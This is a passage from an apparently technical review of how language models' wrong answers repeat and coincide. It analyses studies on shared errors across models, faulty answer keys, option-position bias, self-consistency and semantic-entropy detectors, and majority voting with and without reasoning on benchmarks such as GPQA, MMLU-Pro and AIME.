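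p(1)·p(2) + ρ·√[ p(1)(1 − p(1))·p(2)(1 − p(2)) ]

If both error rates are 20%, independent errors would coincide on 4% of false claims. Using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity, Gorbett and colleagues measured an average error correlation of 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Those correlations would raise the rate of shared error to 9.8% and 8.2%. The actual rates were 9.8% and 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families had a slightly higher rate of shared error than pairs from the same family (8.9% against 8.4%). Picking a more accurate second model would probably help more than picking an unrelated one.

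### When the answer key is wrong

Models may also agree on an answer marked wrong because it is actually correct. Bradley looked for the most extreme cases of agreement and found one question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" option, and six more on which 36 did. In six of these seven questions, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Even if most near-unanimous errors come from faulty keys, most shared errors may not. When a key is wrong and the question is easy, nearly every model gives the true answer and is marked wrong, so looking for near-unanimous errors is a very good way to find faulty keys. Suppose 120 of 12,000 questions have a wrong key, and nearly all models agree on the true answer to six of those. If only one correctly keyed question misleads nearly every model, then six of the seven near-unanimous errors come from faulty keys, although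 99% of the keys are right.

All 37 models missed the same 160 MMLU-Pro questions. If each model had picked at random among nine equally likely wrong options, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, which puts the average at about 61%. The models leaned toward the same wrong answers, but on most of these questions they were far from unanimous. Bradley considers the labeled answer correct and unique in most cases. However, the paper reports a check of only the seven most extreme questions, so the proportion of faulty answer keys among the other shared errors is unknown.

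The same problem affects smaller comparisons. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed six of the 46 GPQA questions, and on one of them every model chose D although the key listed B. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* warns that a minority of the questions it used appear ambiguous or mislabeled. Faulty questions matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the questions still marked wrong. When several strong models repeatedly choose the same wrong option, it makes sense to check the key before looking for a flaw in the models.

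### Agreement about invented facts

In a different experiment, *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) had 13 models write four-option questions about concepts that don't exist. In physics, for instance, a model would make up a phenomenon, ask about it as if it were real and mark one option as correct. The models then answered each other's questions with the options shuffled. These questions have no true answer, so a model can't use knowledge of the subject to pick the marked option.

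There were 8,840 questions on 17 subjects. Half were "direct" questions that a model simply made up. For the other half, the model first wrote a paragraph about a concept it had invented and then based the question on that paragraph. The models answering the questions never saw the paragraphs.

| | Direct questions | Questions based on a hidden paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
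| Average agreement with the key | 54% | 86% |
| Choosing the most probable text | about 33% | roughly 50% to 55% |

The percentages leave out refusals, which were common for some models on the direct questions. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions, compared with 87% of the others.

The third row comes from four open models. Zhou and colleagues measured how probable each option's text was as a reply to the question when the model couldn't see the other options, and picked the most probable one. This method beats guessing but is far less accurate than the models were when they answered normally, so the models were probably also comparing the options with each other. Length was another clue, because for most of the models that wrote questions, the correct option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. The researchers tried 340 of the questions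 themselves and did much worse than the models.

Language models probably write correct options in a distinctive way and can recognize it in each other's questions. The models came from four families but had similar designs and training data, and models from before ChatGPT couldn't do it. So several models can agree strongly on an answer that has no basis in fact. The experiment is weaker evidence about shared errors on ordinary tests, where people usually write the questions and the options contain real information.

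When asked directly whether a paragraph described a real concept, the models often correctly answered that it didn't. The researchers then added a fifth option to the questions based on those paragraphs, saying that the question had no answer because the concept didn't exist. The models chose this option much less often than they identified the concepts as not real when asked directly.

### The sibling puzzle

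The experiments so far don't settle whether models repeat reasoning mistakes when they have all the facts. A family puzzle from 2024 is a clearer case: if Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024), in *Alice in Wonderland*, posed the puzzle with four pairs of numbers and found that most models of the time rarely or never solved it. Their later paper, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (2026), shows how much the results depended on the numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered each version 60 times under each of several prompts. It was right nearly every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had one brother and four sisters. GPT-4 was therefore highly consistent on both of these versions,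 correctly on the first and incorrectly on the second, although its 48% average over all four versions could, on its own, suggest that it was unsure of the puzzle.

On the versions that models usually failed, the most common answer was M, the number of sisters given in the text, so a majority vote would have returned the wrong number. The stronger models mostly answered either M or M + 1, while weaker ones spread their answers over more numbers. The puzzle has no answer options, so a preference for an option letter can't have caused the error.

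As a control, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the same family but asked how many girls there were in total, which is also M + 1. The models did well on all versions of this question, so they could count Alice as a girl and add one. But they did not reliably include her among her brother's sisters. Simple arithmetic doesn't explain the failure either. On the version with one brother and four sisters, adding the two numbers in the text would have given the right answer, 5.

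Asking for more care didn't solve the problem. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reprints a reply to this version that contains step-by-step reasoning, a statement that the logic has been double-checked, and the answer 4.

The success rates are extreme partly because the team ran the models at a temperature of 0.1, where a token that would lead by 60% to 40% at temperature 1 leads by 98% to 2%. A fairly small change in the model's underlying probabilities could therefore turn nearly certain success into nearly certain failure. The team reports that other settings left the main pattern unchanged, but the 60 repetitions are weaker evidence of a firm belief than they would be at temperature 1.

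### Newer models and newer traps

Reasoning models did much better on the sibling puzzle and similar puzzles, but not all of them did so reliably. The sibling puzzle had become well known, so the team tested them on a version about friends. Alice has a given number of male and female friends, everyone is friends with everyone else, and the model has to say how many female friends one of the men has. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model from January 2025, averaged 59%, but its score varied widely with the numbers used in the puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored higher and varied less.

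Success on a published puzzle can also come from training on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle appeared, solved the original almost every time but failed badly on a close variant that was not yet public. When the team trained a small Llama model on examples of the original, its score rose from near 0 to near 1 on most versions of the original, but it still did poorly on the variant. A model that no longer makes a well-known mistake may still make it on a slightly different puzzle.

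In early 2026, newer models showed similar behavior on a new puzzle: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 this question 20 times with no further instructions, and it was wrong every time. Someone answering by coin toss would get all 20 wrong in about one in a million sets of 20.

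*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested seven open models, and six of them preferred walking, the wrong answer, under all six phrasings of the question. Their average preferences were equivalent to probabilities from about 90% to nearly 100%. Hiding the distance moved every model toward driving. As the distance increased, the six models' preference for walking weakened, and they switched to driving somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. Their preference for walking to a coffee shop, where no car is needed, changed with distance in much the same way. The six models seem to have applied a sensible rule about short distances to a case where it doesn't work. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving under all six phrasings, so not every model makes this error.

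These errors can also disappear when the prompt changes. When Jo had Sonnet 4.5 describe the situation and the task before deciding, it was right in 17 of 20 trials. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), its successor, Sonnet 4.6, was right in all 100 trials with the same instructions. But when those instructions were part of a longer prompt, like those used in commercial products, Sonnet 4.6 was right in either 0 or 6 of 20 trials, depending on the prompt.

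*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests 12 models on 1,145 traps of this kind. Each request contains plenty of numbers to calculate with but asks for something impossible, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding 54.8% of the traps, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models avoided fewer than 30%. These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected and rewrote requests until a strong model failed them.

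Many of the failures did not come from missing knowledge. The researchers took cases where a model had noticed the problem but gone along with the request anyway, and asked it about the relevant fact without the original task. The model could often state the fact correctly.

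## Does the model repeat a letter or an answer?

Moving the options can show whether a repeated choice follows the letter or the content. We can give a model the race puzzle in its four rotations, sample five answers to each at a temperature above zero, and count the 20 answers first by letter and then by name.

| Pattern | Count for A, B, C, D | Share SD by letter | Count for Finn, Eli, Gus, Dana | Share SD by name |
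| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter collapse on A | 20, 0, 0, 0 | 0.433 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 |
| Stable wrong answer | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0, 20, 0, 0 | 0.433 |
| Uniform guessing | about 5 each | about 0.10 | about 5 each | about 0.10 |
| Mixed case | 15, 0, 0, 5 | 0.306 | 5, 5, 10, 0 | 0.177 |

A model can't always pick the same letter and also always pick the same name. Eli is at A in only one of the four rotations, so at most five of the 20 answers can be both A and Eli. The number of A's plus the number of Elis is therefore at most 25, and a model that picks A 18 times can pick Eli at most seven times.

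The mixed case shows this limit. The model picks A in three of the rotations, but when Dana is at A, it picks Gus, who is at D. The letter A is picked 15 times and the name Gus 10 times, which gives a χ² of 30 by letter and 10 by name. Both are above the 5% threshold of 7.81, so the model isn't guessing evenly, but the tallies fit at least two other explanations.

The model might lean toward Gus but give A three times the weight of any other letter, like the model in the earlier PriDe example. At a low temperature, it would then produce these 20 answers. Or the model might have no information about who came second, except that it wasn't Dana, who won. If it picks the first option, or the last when Dana is listed first, its answers match those of the model that leans toward Gus in every rotation.

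Reordering the names would distinguish a model that leans toward Gus from one that only rules out Dana. With the order Dana, Gus, Finn, Eli, the first model picks Gus and the second picks Eli. Tallying each rotation separately wouldn't distinguish them, because rotating the list never changes who follows whom, so Gus comes last whenever Dana comes first.

### What a single option order can hide

Many tests show each question in only one order, which can make the results badly misleading. Gemma4-31B, an open Google model, scored 100% on a five-option test about the number of blocks in a 3D object, without seeing any images of the objects. The third option was always correct, and the model chose it every time. Its share SD was 0.4, the maximum for five options. If the correct answers had been spread evenly over the five positions, always choosing the third option would have scored 20%.

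This test, built in October 2026, used a fixed layout to check how far the answer format alone can raise a score. With the images, twelve open models scored 39 percentage points higher on average in this format than when they had to supply the number themselves. But the perfect score doesn't show exactly what Gemma was repeating. The third option was also the middle one, so if the numbers were in ascending order, the model may have been choosing the middle value rather than the third position.

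A model can also repeat the content of an answer. In the same experiments, three models that were given no images answered "3" to every question about how many floors of an object were visible, and were right 43% of the time. The questions had no options, so a preference for a letter or position can't explain the repetition.

An even distribution of letters needs the same care, because it may describe the answer key rather than the model. *Oedipus and the Sphinx* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 1,613 graphic puzzles from intelligence tests and Chinese civil-service exams. An appendix charts the probability of "selecting" each option and reports no significant preference for any of them. But the main text cites the same appendix for the claim that each letter is the correct option in 25% of the four-option questions, give or take 0.7 percentage points. The charts therefore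 almost certainly show the answer key, and they are not evidence that the models lacked a letter preference.

The models' accuracy also can't show whether they were guessing or always choosing one letter. It averaged between 23% and 27%, compared with about 70% for people, and both approaches would give about the same result if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters.

Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, did look at the models' choices, and they corrected them for the key. They gave eight models five-option questions about pictures that defy common sense, such as a burning ice cube. For each model, they grouped the questions by the letter of the gold answer, worked out how often the model chose each letter within each group, and added up the results. Dividing the sums by five gives the letter shares the model would have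 if the key were even:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 26% | 21% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 21% | 26% | 15% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 15% |

All eight models chose E least often, and most of them favored A and C. Part of the preference for A may come from the scoring software, which recorded an A whenever it found no letter in a reply. That default can't explain why GPT-4.1 chose C twice as often as E.

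Lin and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias toward certain positions, possibly because models see few five-option questions in training. However, their correction adjusts for the positions of the right answers but not for those of the tempting wrong ones. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions and options, which people then corrected. If GPT-4.1 tended to put the common-sense wrong answer at A or C and a weak distractor at E, models that chose the common-sense answer would appear to prefer A and C. The almost identical figures for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are consistent with either a shared letter preference or both models choosing the same distractors for their content. Rotating the options would distinguish these explanations.

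### An audit of repeated answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* used 265,000 answers to measure how well a model's agreement with itself predicts whether it is right. 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected the answers from the models. Each student compared two models or two kinds of prompt on the same questions and sampled 50 answers per question at temperature 1. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, and its smaller versions, mini and nano. The questions came from GPQA and from AIME, an American mathematics contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

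Agreement here is the share of the 50 answers that match the most common one. Its rank correlation with whether the most common answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The next table illustrates this weak correlation on GPQA. Each question counts once for every student who ran it, and the last column is calculated from the other figures and each model's overall accuracy.

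| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Right when agreement was that high | Right when it was lower |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | about 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 64% | about 32% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason in steps | 59% | 72% | about 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 52% | about 35% |

Every model was more likely to be correct when its answers agreed more, but GPT-4.1 was still wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 40 of its 50 answers matched. Its answers matched each other more often than mini's did, but it was no more accurate overall (48% correct against 52%). On the same questions, the correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and 0.35 for mini.

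A smaller check on three Claude models, with ten answers per question, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. The audit couldn't control the temperature for these models, so their agreement isn't directly comparable with GPT-4.1's.

Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the stored answers, stopping once a consensus had formed, right or wrong, cut the average number of answers per question from 50 to about 20 without changing the accuracy of the majority answer.

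The students' runs can't show whether GPT-4.1 was repeating a letter or an answer on GPQA, because the options apparently stayed in the same order. For 28% of the GPQA questions, the model was confidently wrong in every student's runs, meaning that at least 80% of the answers matched and at most 30% were right. For example, on two questions with the gold answer at B, the model consistently chose C in every student's runs. The students wrote their own prompts, so these errors didn't depend on one wording, although only about 2.5 students on average tested each question.

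AIME provides a partial comparison because its answers have no letters. Agreement predicted correctness better on AIME than on GPQA for every model and prompt in the audit. We would expect this difference if letter preferences inflated agreement on GPQA, but we would also expect it without them, because wrong answers can scatter much more widely on AIME.

### What happened when the options moved

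The audit therefore included a separate experiment with 48 GPQA questions, 12 with the gold answer at each letter. GPT-4.1 and mini answered each question 50 times with the options in their original order and 50 times in each of two random orders.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer right, original order | 50% | 46% |
| Majority answer right, shuffled | 29% | 39% |
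| Same content won in all three orders | 35% | 56% |
| Majority answers at D, before and after shuffling | about 16% | about 15% |

The third row comes closest to the double tally. If a model ignored the content, either by guessing or by always choosing the same letter, the same content would win in all three orders on only about 6% of questions (one in 16). This happened far more often for both models, so the content clearly influenced their choices. But the winning content still changed at least once on 65% of the questions for mini and 44% for GPT-4.1.

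Some of those changes may have happened by chance. When two options are nearly tied, 50 new answers in the original order could also produce a different winner. The audit didn't include such a repeat, so 65% and 44% are upper limits on the effect of moving the options in this experiment. But average agreement is high, so near-ties are fairly uncommon and unlikely to explain most of the changes.

Both models also chose D less often than the 25% we would expect if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters, and they still did so after the options were shuffled. With 48 questions, a shortfall of this size in one order could easily be chance. The fact that it persisted after shuffling is better evidence that the models avoided the letter D or the last place.

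Mini's accuracy fell by 21 points after the shuffle, and avoiding D doesn't explain the drop. Avoiding D lowers accuracy on questions whose gold answer is at D, which was a quarter of them before the shuffle and should be about a quarter afterwards. The drop might be due to chance, since the 95% intervals for the two accuracies (35% to 65% and 19% to 41%) overlap. Mini might also have seen some of the questions in their original order during training, or the experiment might have recorded some gold answers under the wrong letter when the options moved. The audit's evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

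The paper concludes that a meaningful share of the models' apparent confidence on GPQA comes from the position of the options. The changes in answer content are better evidence for this than the drop in accuracy. We don't know how many of the confident wrong answers kept the same content. Averaging over several option orders might remove much of GPT-4.1's 48% if it consisted mostly of letter preferences, but better shuffling would do little to reduce it if most of those answers were stable and wrong.

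The way the students collected the data adds some uncertainty. They may have shared code, so the 53 sets of runs may not be fully independent, and unreadable replies counted as wrong. Nobody recorded the exact model versions or the dates of the runs. A later rerun of 48 questions with known versions supports the main comparison. Average agreement was 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for mini, while both were right on 48% of the questions. The true error rate at high agreement is probably somewhat below 48%, because some of the answer keys in GPQA are doubtful.

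### Reasoning models on law-school questions

In Ku's tests of reasoning models, GPT-5 answered 98.8% of the 1,037 law-school admission questions correctly with the options in their original order and 98.7% after they were shuffled. Neither a preference for one letter nor memorized letters could produce that result, because the shuffle moved the correct answers. The model could still have memorized the content of the answers, since the questions predated its training cutoff. But accuracy was similar on 77 questions from April 2025, after the training cutoff of every model in the study. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, got all 77 right.

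The even letter counts are much weaker evidence of how these models make mistakes. GPT-5 missed only 12 questions in the original order. If the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters and GPT-5 had chosen A for all 12 of the questions it missed, its letter counts would have a χ² of about 0.6, far below the 9.49 needed to reject an even distribution over five options. A model this accurate could choose the same letter every time it guesses and still pass this test.

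The same test is far more sensitive for the two small models in the study, which were trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The 7-billion-parameter model missed about 449 questions. If 30% of those wrong answers had fallen on one letter, instead of 20%, χ² would have been about 12. Ku found no significant unevenness for either small model, so neither is likely to have a strong preference for one letter.

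In another of Ku's experiments, every model answered each question five times, which shows how much the small models' answers vary when the options stay in place. The 7-billion-parameter model gave five identical answers on 35.3% of the questions. Someone guessing among five options would do so on about one question in 625. The model was therefore consistent far more often than guessing would produce, but on most questions its answer changed at least once.

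If a model's five answers to a question are not all the same, at least four of the ten possible pairs differ. So at least 26% of all pairs differed for this model, and at least 22% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Shuffling the options changed whether their answers were right on 30% and 25% of the questions, respectively. The two measures differ slightly, because a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as a change only in the repeated runs. Still, ordinary variation between runs could account for most of the changes after shuffling, which supports Ku's view that they were random.

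The larger models were unanimous much more often. The next table also shows what happened when Ku replaced the first of the five answers with the majority answer. The counts of wrong first answers are calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Model | Five identical answers | First answer wrong | Corrected by the vote | Made wrong by the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 92.8% | 28 | 18 | 0 |
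| Claude Opus 4 | 91.7% | 30 | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.7% | 25 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.9% | 30 | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92.8% | 29 | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 88.9% | 57 | 11 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 35.3% | 428 | 98 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 44.6% | 374 | 99 | 48 |

Most of GPT-5's errors in this experiment were on questions that it usually got right. Voting corrected 18 of its 28 errors and about half of Gemini's and Kimi's, and a vote can correct a first answer only if the other answers disagree with it. The results in the table therefore don't support Ku's description of the larger models' errors as deterministic, with the same wrong answer typically appearing five times out of five. That description fits the 77 newer questions better, where voting changed nothing for GPT-5, Gemini or DeepSeek-R1, but each of them made only one or two errors there.

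High unanimity thus results mostly from high accuracy. When a model gets 97% of the questions right, its five answers will nearly always match, even if it is quite inconsistent on the few hard questions. GPT-5's overall unanimity rate of 92.8% therefore gives almost no information about whether its wrong answers repeat.

Of the 12 questions that GPT-5 missed in the original order, it missed ten again after the shuffle. Those ten errors might be stable, but Ku reports only whether the answers were right, so GPT-5 may not have chosen the same wrong answer both times.

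## How often repeated answers are wrong, and what reasoning changes

Some researchers have compared a model's wrong answers with each other, which shows how many of its errors repeat. Their results are also relevant to whether agreement among a model's answers becomes better or worse evidence that the answer is right as models get larger and reason more.

### Errors that survive repetition

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's answer to each question at temperature zero and drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called a wrong answer a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise. Two answers counted as the same if a separate language model, trained for this task, classified each as implying the other. Because the team compared written answers by meaning, a preference for option letters is unlikely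 to have caused the repetition.

In a test of nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on questions about science (SciQ) and general knowledge (TriviaQA), the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the small ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Asking a question repeatedly therefore exposes a smaller share of the larger models' errors. Suppose a small model gets 10% of questions wrong consistently and 30% inconsistently, and a large one gets 10% and 5%. The self-consistent share of errors then rises from a quarter to two thirds, even though the total error rate falls from 40% to 15%.

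These counts don't show that large models keep the small models' errors. Some questions may have moved from inconsistent to self-consistent while the model learned the answers to others. An answer can also pass the test without being close to certain. For example, if a one-token answer has an 80% probability at temperature 1 and there is only one alternative, its probability rises to 94% at temperature 0.5, and all 15 samples match it about 40% of the time.

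### Why agreement can't detect them

*Semantic entropy* is a common way to turn repeated answers into a warning signal. It groups answers that mean the same thing and takes the entropy of the groups' shares. On a multiple-choice question, each option's content is one group. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports an example in which a model with half a billion parameters answered D, A, B, D and C in five samples. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. But the token entropy was zero when the model wrote "D". The two figures probably come from different settings, because a model that gives D practically all the probability would also draw D all five times.

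Researchers usually score a warning signal by its *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For semantic entropy, this is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. If two right answers have entropies of 0 and 0.3 and two wrong ones have entropies of 0 and 1.5, the wrong answer has the higher entropy in two of the four pairs and ties in one, so the AUROC is 2.5/4, or 0.625.

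Tan and colleagues tested several signals on each type of error separately. These are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ:

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| The model's own true/false verdict | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
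| The same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The steep drop in semantic entropy's AUROC follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error. If all the samples agree on a wrong answer, the entropy is zero, so at best the detector scores that answer the same as every right answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. Two of the eight values for self-consistent errors are slightly above 0.5, so the detector can't have used exactly the same samples and groups as the definition. The drops in the other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force them to the same extent. Even the probe, a small neural network trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activity, was worse at telling self-consistent errors from right answers.

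In the last row's method, a second model reads the first model's answer, and a second probe looks for signs of error in the second model's internal activity. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores. The team tried this because models often differed in their self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the high match rates between models' wrong answers described earlier, because those rates count only questions that both models got wrong.

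Much of the improvement may come from using a better model rather than a different one. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the combined score worked best with 100% of the weight on the much larger Qwen2.5-72B and none on the smaller model's own activity. Small second models helped too, but less. The method also needs marked answers to train the probes and access to the models' internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

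*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) looks for other information when a vote on a medical question is unanimous. It applies semantic entropy to the reasons given for the shared answer, because the same answer can rest on conflicting reasons. It also retrieves documents with arguments against the consensus and measures how many of the candidate answers survive.

### Most errors can be consistent even when agreement helps

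Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, found many repeated errors in much stronger models. They tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on four sets of finance questions, three of them multiple-choice. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing the question or translating it, and made three variants for each kind of change. A score based on entropy measured how closely the answers to the original and its variants agreed, with 1 meaning complete agreement.

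| Consistency score | Right | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 or higher | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

An inconsistent answer was almost six times as likely to be wrong as a consistent one. Keeping only the consistent answers would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%. The paper emphasizes that a filter based on agreement would still pass most of the errors, because 60% of them had high consistency. If consistency had nothing to do with being right, that share would have been about 90%, since 90% of all the results had high consistency.

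The paper reports that the same wrong answer appeared across all variants in 77.7% of the high-consistency errors. The true figure could be higher, because errors with a consistency of exactly 1 make up 5.05% of all results, or about 96% of the 1,213 high-consistency errors. The results are far from independent. All 23,170 come from about 800 questions, so a question that a model always misses can add many errors to the total.

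The finance models' high-agreement answers were wrong only 5.8% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-4.1 on GPQA in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* The finance test was also easier for its models, which got 91% of the results right, while fewer than half of GPT-4.1's majority answers were right. So an agreement threshold that works on one test may be of little use on a harder one.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) derives the condition under which a threshold would be safe. If a model's wrong answers always split evenly between Eli and Finn, neither can get more than half of all the answers, so agreement above 50% must mean Gus. If they split evenly over three wrong answers, agreement above a third is enough. If all the errors go to Eli, no level of agreement short of 100% is safe. The paper found that when the most common answer was wrong, errors typically spread over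 the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.5 answers, which puts the threshold at about 67% to 75%. These are medians, so many questions would need a higher threshold, and identifying those questions requires the answer key.

### The same model with and without reasoning

Reasoning models usually differ from other models in their training as well, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3, a family of open models, avoids this problem because the same trained model can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. Althoubi ran versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters both ways on GPQA, MMLU-Pro, AIME and two other mathematics tests. Each model answered every question eight times at temperature 0.6.

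The main measure was the collision among wrong answers (the chance that two of them match), here for a single model. If a question has n wrong answers, and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ n(a)(n(a) − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Suppose a model answers the race puzzle eight times, giving the correct answer, Gus, twice, Eli four times, and Finn and Dana once each. Six answers are wrong, so n = 6 and C = (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4. If all six wrong answers were Eli, C would be 1. If errors were independent and equally likely to fall on any distractor, C would average 1/3 with three distractors and 1/9 with nine.

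The last two columns of the table use only questions on which the model made at least two errors in both modes.

| Test and model size | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | On, same questions | Off, same questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA, 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.642 |
| GPQA, 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 0.746 | 0.649 |
| MMLU-Pro, 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.744 | 0.620 |
| MMLU-Pro, 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 0.766 | 0.678 |
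| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.457 | 0.374 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 0.453 | 0.297 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.130 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.274 | 0.139 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | too few | too few |

Wrong answers matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, all ten would come out this way about once in 1,000 times, but they involve only two models and aren't fully independent. Six of the ten differences are clearly above zero on their own. On GPQA, errors were far from evenly spread even without reasoning. The 8B model's wrong answers matched at a rate of 0.650 without reasoning and 0.771 with it. If the two less common wrong options share the remaining errors equally, the most common wrong option's share of the errors rose from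 79% to 87%.

The matched columns are the better evidence because they compare the same questions with and without reasoning. Reasoning made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors came from fewer and probably harder questions. For example, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 MATH-500 questions without reasoning but on only 25 with it. In the matched columns, collision was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

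Althoubi argues that a letter preference can't explain the rise on GPQA and MMLU-Pro because the weights and the prompt were the same in both modes. The argument isn't quite conclusive, since a model's letter preference may change once it has written out its reasoning. The rise on the mathematics tests is stronger evidence because those tests have no lettered options.

Faulty answer keys could explain part of the effect, because better reasoning makes a model repeat the true answer more often, and a faulty key marks that answer wrong. Matching doesn't remove questions with faulty keys and may even make them more common, because both modes tend to be marked wrong on them.

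Reasoning can also make models more confident in their mistakes. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. Reasoning raised the models' confidence in both right and wrong answers, but more so in wrong ones.

### What concentrated errors cost a vote

Althoubi found that reasoning barely reduced the overall benefit of voting, even though voting works best when errors scatter and reasoning makes them scatter less. This is because reasoning also left fewer questions for the vote to decide. The spread of errors matters only when at least one answer to a question is right but fewer than half are. The share of questions with fewer than half right, including those with none, fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average when reasoning was switched on. Most of that drop came from the mathematics tests. On GPQA, the 8B model's share fell only from 47.0% to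 33.9%.

When the right answer appeared in only a minority of the eight answers, it won the vote 9.8% of the time for four reasoning models and 14.4% of the time for four models without reasoning. The gap is in the expected direction, but small enough that it could be due to chance.

On MATH-500, a vote of eight gained both the reasoning models and the models without reasoning about a quarter of the points still available to them. The reasoning models' accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the others, because it was already about 96%. On the other four tests, the reasoning models gained a larger share of the available points, 16% compared with 9%.

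With reasoning on, agreement also remained useful for telling right majority answers from wrong ones, though less so on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA, its AUROC barely changed (0.74 with and without reasoning for the 8B model, and 0.77 for the 32B model). On MMLU-Pro, it fell from 0.85 to 0.72 for the 8B model and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the 32B model.

No signal can reach an AUROC of 1 on a multiple-choice test if some right answers are lucky guesses, because a lucky guess looks like an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows a share K of the answers and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c, so

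K = (a − c)/(1 − c)

and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

Gemma-3-12B got 38.6% of its GPQA answers right, which implies that it could answer about 18% of the questions and guessed the rest. More than half of its right answers would then be lucky guesses, which would limit its AUROC to 0.735. Its actual AUROC of 0.605 is poor, but less poor compared with 0.735 than with 1.

Giving extra weight to more confident answers didn't improve the votes. Althoubi tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five tests, 280 combinations in all, and none was significantly better than a plain majority vote after correction for the number of comparisons. The weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

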